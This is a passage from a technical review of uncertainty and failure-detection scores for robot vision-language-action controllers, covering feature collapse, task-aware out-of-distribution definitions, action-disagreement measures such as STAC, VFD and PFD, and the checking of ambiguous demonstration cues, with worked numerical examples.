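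The table also shows that the score stops rising beyond about three bandwidths, so it cannot separate a moderately strange input from an extremely strange one. If the bandwidth is too small, nearly every new input scores close to 1, and if it is too large, nearly every input looks familiar. For one of their scores, Keller and colleagues set the bandwidth from the data. They measure the distance from each training point to its $\sqrt{N}$-th nearest neighbour, rounded up, where $N$ is the number of training points (the 38th neighbour when $N$ is 1,437). They then choose the bandwidth that makes the similarity 0.5 at the median of these distances.

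The scores, called heads, were fitted to SmolVLA, a small flow-matching controller. One head uses the final output of the vision-language model, a list of 2,888 numbers that PCA reduces to 512. Another uses the representation in the action head near the end of the flow, again from fixed noise. Both rescale the representation by its covariance, so the kernel uses a form of Mahalanobis distance measured to each training point instead of to one mean. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the first head and 38.8 minutes with a score that compares two separately trained controllers.

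When the head is refitted with a new demonstration, the score for that demonstration's opening view falls immediately. This helps a system that uses the score to request new demonstrations, because the lower score makes it less likely to request the same one twice. But the score falls whether or not the controller has learned anything from the demonstration, so a low score near a training point does not mean that the robot can do the task there.

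### Feature collapse

None of these methods can distinguish two observations that have the same representation, because they compute the score from that representation. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues studied the extreme case, feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as training inputs.

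Some image classifiers place a Gaussian process on top of a neural network and train the two together. One term in the training loss is the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix, with some noise added to its diagonal. For two inputs with similarity $c$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is $1.01^2 - c^2$, which is about 1.02 if their features are far apart and 0.02 if they coincide. Minimising this term therefore rewards the network for moving features together.

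The remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. For positive constants $a$ and $b$, the features must satisfy

$$a\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper one prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump. Van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate these limits by restricting the size of the weights and adding connections that carry each layer's input forward.

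They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the uncertainty could identify pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. Without the constraint, one method classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. With the constraint, its AUROC rose to 0.959. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. The result still shows that a network can be accurate on familiar data while retaining almost no information about whether an input is familiar.

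Robot controllers have a different training objective, but behaviour cloning can also lead them to discard information, because the loss rewards only features that help predict the demonstrated actions. If every bottle in the demonstrations was plastic, the network does not need to represent the material, and it may give a glass bottle the same features as a plastic one. The robot would then squeeze the glass bottle just as hard, and its unfamiliarity score would be low. Keller and colleagues do not impose the distance constraint because that would require retraining the controller. They list feature collapse as a limitation of their method.

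Averaging and compression can hide a difference even if the controller retains it. Keller and colleagues shifted the reported position of the robot's hand by 3 cm and measured how well each head separated the altered inputs from unaltered ones. The head on the vision-language model had an AUROC of 0.50, while a head that read only the robot's state had 1.00. The state supplies eight of the first head's 2,888 input numbers, which probably explains why that head missed the shift. Xu and colleagues describe the opposite imbalance, in which their learned scores sometimes relied on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

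### Harmless changes that raise the score

A representation that preserves every difference causes the opposite problem, because the score then rises for changes that do not affect the task. When Keller and colleagues added mild noise to both camera images, they observed no loss of success, but the head that read the wrist camera still separated noisy from clean images with an AUROC of 0.82. A new table texture gave 0.89 on the same head. Separate heads help a person locate a change but not judge whether it matters. Unusual wording raises the instruction head's score, and a moved camera raises the score of that camera's head.

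Whether such a change is harmless depends on the controller, as it did on LIBERO-PRO. *Mask World Model* (2026) reports real-robot trials with an unfamiliar tablecloth, after each controller had trained on 50 demonstrations per task. One controller, GE-ACT, succeeded in 3.8% of trials. Another, designed to focus on the meaningful parts of the scene, succeeded in 27.5%. The background is irrelevant to the task, but a controller may have learned to depend on it. Most of these trials failed, so an alarm for the new tablecloth would have been correct in most of them.

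Reducing feature collapse therefore increases oversensitivity, and vice versa. Ignoring the colour of a cup helps if the same grasp works for every colour, but it is dangerous if the red cup is the hot one. The distance constraint does not resolve this trade-off, because it preserves all differences, relevant or not.

### Counting only changes that matter to the task

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues addressed this problem before VLAs existed, in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018). They considered a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes the camera image unfamiliar but has no bearing on collisions, so they measured uncertainty about whether a planned movement would end in a collision.

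Their method first trains a variational autoencoder on ordinary images. At run time, its encoder converts the new image $x^*$ into a distribution over a short code $z$. The system samples several codes and decodes each into an image $x$ that resembles the training data. A collision predictor with uncertain weights $w$ then processes these images together with the planned actions $A$. The probability of the outcome $y$, collision or no collision, is

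$$p(y \mid x^*, A) = \iiint p(y \mid x, A, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid x^*)\; dw\, dx\, dz$$

With a black ceiling, the decoded images may differ in colour but should all lead to the same prediction. The images should differ in layout when there is an unfamiliar obstacle, and the predictions should then disagree. This step improved four existing uncertainty methods in simulation and on data from a remote-controlled car, allowing a better balance between time spent driving autonomously and crashes avoided.

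The weak point is the encoder, which was trained only on ordinary images and may behave unpredictably on others. McAllister and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out features that hardly varied in training, and the decoder to replace them with typical ones. This is desirable when the feature is an unfamiliar ceiling, but if the same process removed a new kind of obstacle, the system would confidently predict a clear path.

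Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, changed the definition of OOD itself. Let $C_E(\pi)$ be the cost of using controller $\pi$ in environment $E$, for example 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. A new distribution of environments $\mathcal{D}'$ counts as OOD only if the expected cost is higher than under the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

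$$\mathbb{E}_{E' \sim \mathcal{D}'}\big[C_{E'}(\pi)\big] > \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C_E(\pi)\big]$$

Under this definition, a change of colour that leaves performance intact is not OOD at all.

The expected cost on the training distribution is unknown, so the method trains the controller in a way that gives an upper limit on it. This limit holds with a chosen probability and equals the average cost in the training environments plus a margin that shrinks as the number of those environments grows. The robot then runs in the new environments, and the detector reports a shift if the average cost there is too far above the limit to be explained by chance.

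Hoeffding's inequality shows why a few trials can be enough to detect a shift. If the true failure rate is at most $b$, the chance that the observed rate over $n$ independent trials reaches $b + t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. If $b$ is 0.2, the probability of eight or more failures in ten trials is at most $e^{-7.2}$, or about 0.0007, so a shift is very likely. For three or more failures in ten, the bound is 0.82, so three failures are no evidence of a shift. Farid, Veer and colleagues tested their detectors on grasping and on a drone that had to avoid obstacles, and detected harmful changes within a handful of trials.

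To achieve this precision, the detector needs the outcome of each rollout, so it can't warn of the first failure. It also assesses a set of environments, whereas a robot often needs an assessment of its current view. The limit depends on a special training procedure, so the method can't be applied directly to an existing VLA.

A year later, the same group removed some of these restrictions in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022). They ran an existing controller in many environments, recorded which rollouts failed, and trained a second network to predict failure from the observations so far. They proved upper bounds on this network's rates of false alarms and missed failures, and tested it on drone flight and grasping. These bounds hold only for new environments from the same distribution as the recorded ones,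 and the training requires examples of failure.

Failures are hard to collect and too varied to list, so FAIL-Detect, FIPER and VLA-FAIL use no failure data and return to measuring novelty. They try to keep the measure relevant by using the controller's representations. FIPER raises an alarm only if the predicted actions are also uncertain, so a harmless novelty such as a black cup need not stop the robot.

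*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (August 2026) proposes a score that comes closer to the older aim of measuring the effect on the task. It uses a VLA's internal features to estimate how far the task has advanced. If the robot enters a situation it cannot handle, the estimate should stop rising. In principle, a new cup colour would not affect this signal as long as the work continued. The evaluation treated images altered with noise, colour shifts, blur or occlusion as OOD, so its AUROC figures measure how well the method detects these alterations and don't show whether harmless ones leave the signal unaffected.

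## Scores that measure disagreement between predicted actions

An unfamiliar object, such as a black cup, may not change what the robot should do, so another group of scores is based on the predicted actions instead of the input. These scores compare several predictions for the same moment and treat wide disagreement as a sign that the controller is unreliable.

### Sampling the weights of a small network

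Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained controllers whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. Training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The loss rewards agreement with the demonstrations and penalises distance from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so a weight that the demonstrations hardly constrain keeps a wide distribution. At each step the algorithm draws $M$ complete sets of weights $w_i$ and computes an action from each. The robot executes the average action, and the score is the standard deviation of the actions, averaged over their $D$ dimensions:

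$$a_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_{w_i}(x_t), \qquad \sigma_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \operatorname{std}_i\big[\pi_{w_i,d}(x_t)\big]$$

The robot encounters a series of contexts, which are versions of one task that differ in a hidden quantity such as the mass of a part. A single observation does not reveal the mass, so the input $x_t$ is a window of recent states, actions and rewards.

The algorithm decides when to request demonstrations by smoothing $\sigma_t$ over the last $m$ steps and comparing the result with $c\,\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the average uncertainty over the contexts in which the controller has already trained and $c$ is a chosen factor. If $\Omega$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 1.5, the robot stops when the smoothed score exceeds 0.3. The controller then receives demonstrations for the current context, retrains on all its data and restarts the attempt with an updated $\Omega$.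 Because $\Omega$ starts at 0, the robot always requests demonstrations in its first context. Unlike a fixed threshold, $c\,\Omega$ adjusts to the scale of the network's scores.

Thakur and colleagues tested the score on a physical Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing up and balance a pole hanging from its end. They created contexts by attaching different weights to the pole, trained the controller in one context and ran it five times in each. Higher uncertainty went with lower reward, but they give no correlation coefficient. Uncertainty and reward are both totals over an episode, so the result does not show how early the score rises. The pendulum is also far simpler than manipulation, with a four-dimensional state, a one-dimensional action, and no camera image or object to grasp.

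They tested the requests only in simulation, on running and swimming robots, with previously trained controllers as demonstrators. In one test, the first two contexts were similar and the third was different. The algorithm made its first two requests in the first and third contexts, and earned more reward over all contexts than a learner that made its requests in the first two. With the contexts in random order, it earned almost as much reward as a learner that requested demonstrations every time, but made fewer requests. Lowering $c$ or $m$ increased the number of requests but added little reward.

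In this network each set of weights gives one action, so predicted actions differ only because the weights differ. A flow-matching controller can also produce different actions when only its starting noise changes. Scores for these controllers therefore either keep the weights fixed and compare outputs, or vary the weights.

### Several samples from one controller

The simplest score for a fixed controller is the variance across several action chunks, each generated from different starting noise. Lee and Har include it as a baseline, with five samples. However, high variance may be harmless.

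Suppose a robot must choose a horizontal position for its gripper, and the controller generates ten samples. The table gives the variance of the samples and their entropy when grouped into cells 1 cm wide. Entropy, in bits, is 0 if all samples fall into one cell and rises as they spread evenly over more cells.

| Situation | Sampled positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good grasps | Five at −5 cm, five at +5 cm | 25 cm² | 1 bit |
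| No clear grasp | One every centimetre from −4.5 to +4.5 cm | 8.25 cm² | 3.3 bits |
| The target has moved to +10 cm, and the robot goes to its old position | Ten at 0 cm | 0 cm² | 0 bits |

The variance is highest in the harmless case because the two good grasps are far apart. An alarm level of 10 cm² would stop the robot there and let it continue in the other two cases. Entropy puts the first two cases in the right order. It ignores the distance between the grasps and measures only how many cells the samples occupy and how evenly. Neither measure can detect the error in the last row, where every sample is the same.

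Römer, Kobras and colleagues use entropy for the action part of FIPER. Their score, action-chunk entropy (ACE), requires a batch of $B$ chunks for each observation. The system converts the actions into positions of the robot's hand and divides the space at each future step into cells. If $p_{i,c}$ is the share of samples in cell $c$ at step $i$ of an $H$-step chunk, the score is

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c} p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

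ACE treats each step of a chunk separately because one grid for whole chunks would have far too many cells to fill. It uses hand positions rather than joint velocities, which can vary even when the path is not in doubt. The score can therefore be low when predictions differ only in when the gripper closes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also tried full poses, which include the hand's orientation, but found no improvement.

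The number of samples, $B$, limits the score, because the entropy at one step cannot exceed $\log_2 B$. This limit is 8 bits for the 256 samples that FIPER uses on some tasks and 4.9 bits for the 30 it uses on another. Lee and Har use five samples, which lowers the limit to 2.3 bits, so five samples that all differ score only 1.3 bits more than an even choice between two good grasps.

Cell size also affects the entropy. FIPER sets it to a fixed fraction of the range of actions in successful rollouts. When Römer, Seeliger and colleagues used ACE as a baseline, they set the cell width to 3% of the range of the current samples, which worked better in their experiments. Samples spread over 1 mm then have the same entropy as samples spread in the same pattern over 10 cm. ACE results from different papers therefore do not always refer to the same quantity.

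### Agreement between successive predictions

Many controllers execute only part of each chunk before predicting again, so successive chunks include actions for some of the same time steps. If each chunk has 16 actions and the robot executes eight, the last eight actions of the old chunk overlap with the first eight of the new one. Large differences between them suggest that the robot keeps changing its plan or that the scene has not developed as the earlier actions required.

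Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap in Sentinel, a system that monitors a robot while it works. Their score, statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), draws 32 to 256 chunks at each prediction and compares the old batch with the new one over the overlapping steps. One of the distances they use is the maximum mean discrepancy. For samples $a, a'$ from the old batch and $b, b'$ from the new one,

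$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical action sequences and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the similarity between the two routes is almost 0. If the old and new batches are each split evenly between the routes, the distance is $0.5 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$, so STAC does not flag this free choice, although plain variance would. If all the old samples go left and all the new ones go right, the distance is 2, and the total soon becomes high if the robot keeps switching.

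STAC's score can rise when the robot commits to a route, even though nothing is wrong. If the old batch is split evenly between left and right and the new one goes entirely right, the distance is $0.5 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Römer, Kobras and colleagues observed this problem in their tasks, most of which allow several solutions.

A robot can also fail while all its predictions agree. Agia and colleagues changed the scene in ways that mostly made the robot fail without moving erratically, for example by stalling or drifting away. STAC detected only 44% of these failures. Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the rollout and a description of the task to a vision-language model, which checks whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two detectors caught 93% of the failures. The video check takes 14 seconds on average with GPT-4o, so it is better suited to detecting a stalled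 robot than an imminent collision.

In VLA-FAIL, Seligmann and colleagues use a cheaper comparison that needs only the chunks the controller generates anyway. Let $H$ be the length of a chunk and $R$ the number of actions executed from it. For the three coordinates $d$ of the hand's position, action chunk consistency is

$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{3(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\big|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\big|$$

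The divisor $v_d$ is the range of movement in the overlapping part of the new chunk, with a lower limit so that the score does not become very large when the robot is nearly still. Dividing by this range makes the same mismatch count more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. For example, a mismatch of 1 cm in one coordinate contributes 0.5 before averaging if the hand moves 2 cm, but only 0.05 if it moves 20 cm.

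A single pair of chunks may differ by chance, so the detector smooths the score by setting $s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t$. If the smoothed score starts at 0, one raw score of 1 raises it to 0.1, and ten in a row raise it to 0.65. Seligmann and colleagues found this strong smoothing necessary for good detection, though it also delays the alarm.

Chunk consistency compares the new plan with the one the robot was following, not with every alternative it might have sampled. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that this reduces false alarms when the robot commits to one route. Their complete detector, which also includes the Mahalanobis score, increased the time per prediction from 77 to 78 milliseconds for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for another controller, X-VLA.

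STAC and chunk consistency both need overlapping chunks. Lee and Har let the robot execute every action in a chunk before predicting again, so neither method could have worked in their experiments.

### Disagreement between trained models

Comparing the actions predicted by models with different weights targets epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble provides these models, but the comparison must exclude the harmless variation within each model's own predictions. Suppose two identical models each choose a grasp at −5 or +5 cm with equal probability. Independent samples from the two are 10 cm apart half the time and identical otherwise, so their average distance is 5 cm even though the models agree completely.

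Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which Römer, Seeliger and colleagues proposed in June 2026, avoids this problem. It compares the models while they generate an action instead of comparing the finished actions. The derivation starts from a definition of epistemic uncertainty that does not rely on variance. Let $p_i$ be the distribution over action chunks from model $i$, and $\bar p$ the average of these distributions over $M$ models. The uncertainty is the average KL divergence of each model from this average:

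$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

The KL divergence is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. $I$ is 0 for two models that both choose left or right at random, and 1 bit if one always chooses left and the other always chooses right. In the earlier example that the variance formula misses, one model alternates between $-1$ and $+1$ and the other is always at 0. $I$ is also 1 bit there, because one action is enough to identify the model that produced it.

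The average distribution $\bar p$ is awkward to compute for flow-matching models, so the next step replaces it with comparisons between pairs. The KL divergence is convex in its second argument, which means that the divergence from an average is at most the average of the divergences:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar p\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, p_j\big)$$

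If one model chooses the action "left" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the left side is 0.53 bits and the right side is 1.27 bits. The gap can grow without limit, because with two models the left side never exceeds 1 bit while the right side is unbounded. VFD is therefore useful for ranking inputs, but it does not measure how much information is missing.

The last step expresses each pairwise divergence through the velocity fields, the directions that the networks learn for turning noise into actions. Let $s$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action chunk. At $s = 0$ both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so their divergence is 0, and the final divergence is the sum of its increases along the way. For velocity fields $u^1$ and $u^2$ and densities $p_s^1$ and $p_s^2$ of the partly formed actions, the rate of increase is

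$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_s^1}\Big[\big(u_s^1(x)-u_s^2(x)\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla\log p_s^1(x)-\nabla\log p_s^2(x)\big)\Big]$$

If training blends noise and actions along straight lines, each gradient follows from the velocity:

$$\nabla\log p_s(x) = \frac{s\,u_s(x)-x}{1-s}$$

Subtracting the gradients at the same point removes $x$ and leaves the velocity difference times $s/(1-s)$. The divergence is then a weighted sum of squared differences:

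$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_s^1}\big\lVert u_s^1(x)-u_s^2(x)\big\rVert^2\,ds$$

In practice the algorithm starts a small batch of noise samples and follows one model's flow in $N$ steps. At each step $s_\ell$ it evaluates the other model's network at the same partly formed action. It repeats this with the roles exchanged and averages over all pairs:

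$$u_{\text{VFD}} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\sum_{i\ne j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\big\lVert v^i(x^{(i)}_\ell,o)-v^j(x^{(i)}_\ell,o)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $v^i$ is the learned velocity field of model $i$, $o$ is the observation and $x^{(i)}_\ell$ is a point on the path of model $i$. The score is exactly 0 for two identical models, no matter how many good grasps there are.

A few steps can be enough to approximate the KL divergence closely, as a one-dimensional example shows. If two models produce Gaussian actions with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart, the exact KL divergence is 0.5. Their velocities at stage $s$ differ by $(1-s)/\big((1-s)^2+s^2\big)$, and the weighted sum over ten steps gives 0.498. The weight on each disagreement rises from 0 at the first step to 1 halfway and 9 at the last. The theorem assumes exact velocity fields, but a trained network only approximates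 one, so VFD is an estimate and not a guaranteed bound.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues fine-tune copies of one pre-trained VLA, usually two, on the same data in different random orders, because training several VLAs from scratch would be very expensive.

If VFD measures missing knowledge, demonstrations of tasks with high scores should be especially useful. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested this with SAVE, a procedure that averages the score over each task's possible starting views, selects tasks with higher averages more often, and picks the highest-scoring view of the selected task for the next demonstration. On ten long simulated tasks, choosing tasks this way instead of uniformly raised SmolVLA's success rate by 11.1 percentage points. On three real tasks, with partial credit for completed stages, SAVE reached an average success of 47% after 150 demonstrations, 8 to 25 points above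 the alternatives. These results support interpreting VFD as epistemic uncertainty, at least when it is averaged over a task.

### Random changes to the weights

Lee and Har avoid training a second model. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), also from June 2026, makes small random changes to a finished controller and measures how much its actions change. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, variant $k$ uses

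$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\!\top}$$

The change is called low-rank because the matrices $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ have only $r$ columns each. Their entries are independent Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change. The experiments use $r = 64$, so changing a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix requires about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. For $\pi_{0.5}$, Lee and Har change one matrix in every layer of the vision-language model except the first, and leave the action head unchanged.

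The original controller and four variants each predict an action chunk of $H$ steps and $D$ dimensions. All five start from the same noise, and each variant keeps its random changes for the whole episode. If $a^{(k)}_{h,d}$ is the predicted action of variant $k$ at step $h$ in dimension $d$, the score is

$$u = \frac{1}{HD}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\operatorname{Var}_k\big[a^{(k)}_{h,d}\big]$$

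The robot executes only the original controller's actions, and the detector averages the score over the last five predictions.

The shared noise removes much of the harmless variation, since similar models usually turn the same noise into the same grasp. But if the noise lies near the boundary between two good grasps, a small change in the weights can change which one a model predicts. With four predictions at −5 cm and one at +5 cm, the variance is 16 cm², although all five grasps are good. VFD is less affected because it compares velocities at the same point, where a small change in the network causes only a small difference.

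A more basic difference from an ensemble is that nothing ensures PFD's variants still fit the demonstrations. Each member of an ensemble has learned to reproduce them, so the members tend to agree on familiar inputs. PFD makes its variants by randomly changing certain weights, and the data do not determine these changes. The score measures how sensitive the actions are to them. Lee and Har expect low sensitivity where training has constrained the controller well, which is plausible but does not follow from the formula.

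The strength therefore has to be chosen by experiment. Lee and Har chose $\sigma = 0.6$ for $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, 0.1 for the version trained on the real cup task, and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, a controller without flow matching. In 30 rollouts of the cup task, the AUROC was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1 but 0.40 at 0.3. PFD requires no further training, but Lee and Har chose the strength using rollouts labelled as successes and failures, including ten failures on the real robot. A user without recorded failures would need another way to choose it.

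### What the additional computation costs

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues measured how much time several versions of VFD added to each prediction on a real robot. The faster versions evaluate the disagreement at fewer stages of the flow or with fewer noise samples. The last version replaces the second trained model with a copy that has random noise added to its weights, which is similar to PFD.

| Models compared | Flow stages | Noise samples | Added time | Total time relative to the controller alone |
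|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained models | 4 | 8 | 251 ms | 2.48 times |
| Two trained models | 4 | 8 | 89 ms | 1.53 times |
| Two trained models | 1 | 8 | 49 ms | 1.29 times |
| Two trained models | 1 | 1 | 32 ms | 1.19 times |
| One trained model and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 29 ms | 1.17 times |

These figures imply that the controller alone takes about 170 ms. Going from two models to four adds the most time, because the number of pairs rises from one to six. It raised balanced accuracy on the real tasks from 0.73 to 0.78, while the fastest version with two trained models reached 0.70. The times were measured on a powerful graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090, and exclude training the additional models. Lee and Har acknowledge that PFD's extra predictions take time but report no timings.

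### Errors that all variants share

Disagreement can reveal only errors that differ between models. Let $a^*$ be the correct action, $b$ an error that all the models share and $e_i$ the individual deviation of model $i$. Then

$$a_i = a^* + b + e_i, \qquad a_i - a_j = e_i - e_j$$

The shared error $b$ cancels when one model's prediction is subtracted from another's. If two models put a bowl down 9.8 and 10.2 cm to the left of the plate, their disagreement is 0.4 cm, although both miss by about 10 cm. Adding models of the same kind gives a better estimate of their individual deviations but no information about $b$.

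The models are likely to share errors if the demonstrations have a gap. For example, if the plate was in the same place in every recording, moving to the plate and moving to that place fit the data equally well. Varying the weights helps if some models learn to follow the plate and others learn to go to that place, because their predictions differ once somebody moves the plate. If they all learn to go to that place, the score can stay low while the robot puts the bowl on the bare table.

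Both teams create their models in ways that make shared errors more likely. The VFD models start from the same pre-trained weights and learn from the same demonstrations, so they differ only because of randomness in fine-tuning. PFD's variants are altered copies of a single controller and share an action head, so a mistake in the head may appear in all of them.

Changing a controller's weights can sometimes expose a memorised habit. In Lee and Har's experiments, PFD's score crossed the alarm level before the robot failed by putting the bowl down at the plate's old position, so the variants must have disagreed even though the original controller followed its habit. PFD also had a higher AUROC than action sampling in all twelve groups of altered tasks, which suggests that varying the weights adds information about failure. Neither team reports how often all the variants made the same mistake,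 so the share of failures that disagreement cannot detect is unknown. Separately pre-trained controllers would probably share fewer errors, but if they learned the task from the same demonstrations, they would still share any gap in those demonstrations.

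## Demonstrations that do not identify the task

Several copies of a controller that receive the same misleading cue may all agree on the wrong task. The cue therefore needs a separate check, and what that check should do depends on what is wrong with the cue.

### What can be wrong with a cue

The table lists five problems for a robot that has to push one of two objects to a goal area, as in PETNet's benchmark.

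| Problem | Example | What a good detector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cue | The arm pushes both objects into the goal area | Give a high score before the robot moves, so that the robot can ask which object the user meant |
| Occluded cue | One object hides the other from the camera | Give a high score and request a recording from another angle |
| Badly executed cue | The arm misses the cup, returns and pushes it to the goal | Give a low score, because the target is still clear |
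| Cue for another task | The user wants the cup moved, but the video shows the arm pushing the bowl | Compare the video with an instruction, or ask the user to confirm the task |
| Impossible cue | The video shows a cup, but there are only bowls on the robot's table | Compare the video with the robot's own view, and stop |

A score that depends only on the cue, like PETNet's variance, cannot detect that a cue shows the wrong task or an impossible one. A clear video of an arm pushing a cup gets the same score whether the user wants the cup or the bowl moved. Conversely, a detector that reacts to unusual motion may reject a badly executed cue even though the robot could have inferred the task correctly.

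*TATIC* (2026), a system that infers what a person wants from physical corrections to a robot's motion, separates ambiguity from impossibility by counting feasible targets. A planner proposes two next targets, and the system checks which of them the current state of the task allows. If it allows only one, the target is clear. If it allows neither, something is inconsistent. If it allows both, the target is ambiguous, and the system computes the entropy of its preference between them, which is 1 for an even split and 0.47 for a split of 90% to 10%. Checking the targets requires an explicit description of the task's state, which a network that processes videos does not normally have.

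A cue's impossibility can also be a matter of degree. *The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark for imitating human videos, has four levels of increasing difference between the robot's scene and the video's. One video shows a person making tea with a tea bag. If the robot's table had only loose tea and a strainer, the demonstrated movements would not work, but the robot could still make tea. A detector that stopped the robot at every mismatch would reject cues that a capable robot could use.

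A clear cue may still show something the controller cannot do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) treats this problem separately from ambiguity. A verifier builds a set of plausible options, and if there is more than one, the robot asks the user a question. This happens, for example, when the robot is told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side" but does not know which hand that is. If none of the controller's sampled motions would work, a question about the task would not help, so the robot asks a person to correct its motion.

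### The demonstrations with the highest variance

Matsushima and colleagues first tested PETNet's variance on the ordinary pushing dataset. They ranked the demonstrations by the variance that the trained task embedding network gave them, and presented six of the 13 with the highest variance. In five of the six, the arm pushes both objects, and in two of these the objects also overlap in the image. In the remaining one, the target is completely hidden behind the other object. The examples come from both training and held-out tasks, and training used no labels marking demonstrations as good or bad.

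The finding is useful for cleaning a dataset, because checking the top of the ranking soon turns up faulty recordings. It also fits the earlier suggestion that the variance stays high when a cue lacks ordinary features, since the last frame in these examples probably doesn't show one clear target in the goal area. However, overlapping objects may also be rare in this dataset, so the variance could be high because the image is unusual rather than because the task is unclear. Testing this would require cues that look equally unusual but leave no doubt about the target.

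Inspecting only the top 13 cues in the ranking can't show how many bad demonstrations the variance missed. Those 13 are about 0.26% of the 5,058 cues (six for each of 843 tasks). Suppose that 50 cues are bad, including all of the top 13. If the other 37 also rank above every good cue, the AUROC for detecting bad cues is 1. If the 37 are spread evenly through the rest of the ranking, it is (13 + 37 × 0.5)/50, or 0.63. Inspecting the top 13 would find 13 bad cues in both cases.

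It also cannot show how many good demonstrations score as high as bad ones. Matsushima and colleagues describe six of the top 13, so the other seven may be good. Even if all 13 are bad, a useful alarm threshold would have to be lower to catch the other bad ones. In the example with evenly spread cues, flagging 45 of the 50 bad demonstrations would also flag about 4,300 good ones.

### A labelled version of the test

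Labelling the cues would answer both questions. Two people who do not know the variances could watch each cue and write down which object the robot should push, or that they cannot tell. A cue would count as good if both people name the true target recorded in the dataset. They should judge the full video and, separately, the two frames that PETNet receives, because a cue may be clear in the video but ambiguous in the two frames, in which case PETNet should output a high variance.

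The two people could label only the 200 cues with the highest variance and a random 500 of the remaining 4,858. If the random sample contained four bad cues, the estimate for the whole remainder would be about 39, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 100. A precise estimate would need a larger sample. The labels would also allow the AUROC to be computed separately for ambiguous, occluded and badly executed cues, because a low score is correct for a badly executed cue if the target is clear.

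Cues for another task are easier to produce. The experimenter can give the robot a cue from one task in the scene of another, so the label is known exactly. The robot could still do the cued task if both tasks use the same two objects, but not if they use different ones.

A last step would be to replace the flagged cues and measure whether the robot succeeds more often. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports such a measurement for training data, where the fault is a written instruction that does not match the recorded motion. On real robots, controllers trained on the uncorrected data succeeded 73.8% of the time on average. The rate was 90.0% after the auditing method found and replaced suspicious instructions, compared with 85.0% for another detection method. Deleting the suspicious recordings instead also removed useful examples of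 movement, which hurt performance most when the robot had to place an object. This suggests that requesting a better cue is preferable to rejecting a bad one.

### Comparing the rollout with the demonstration

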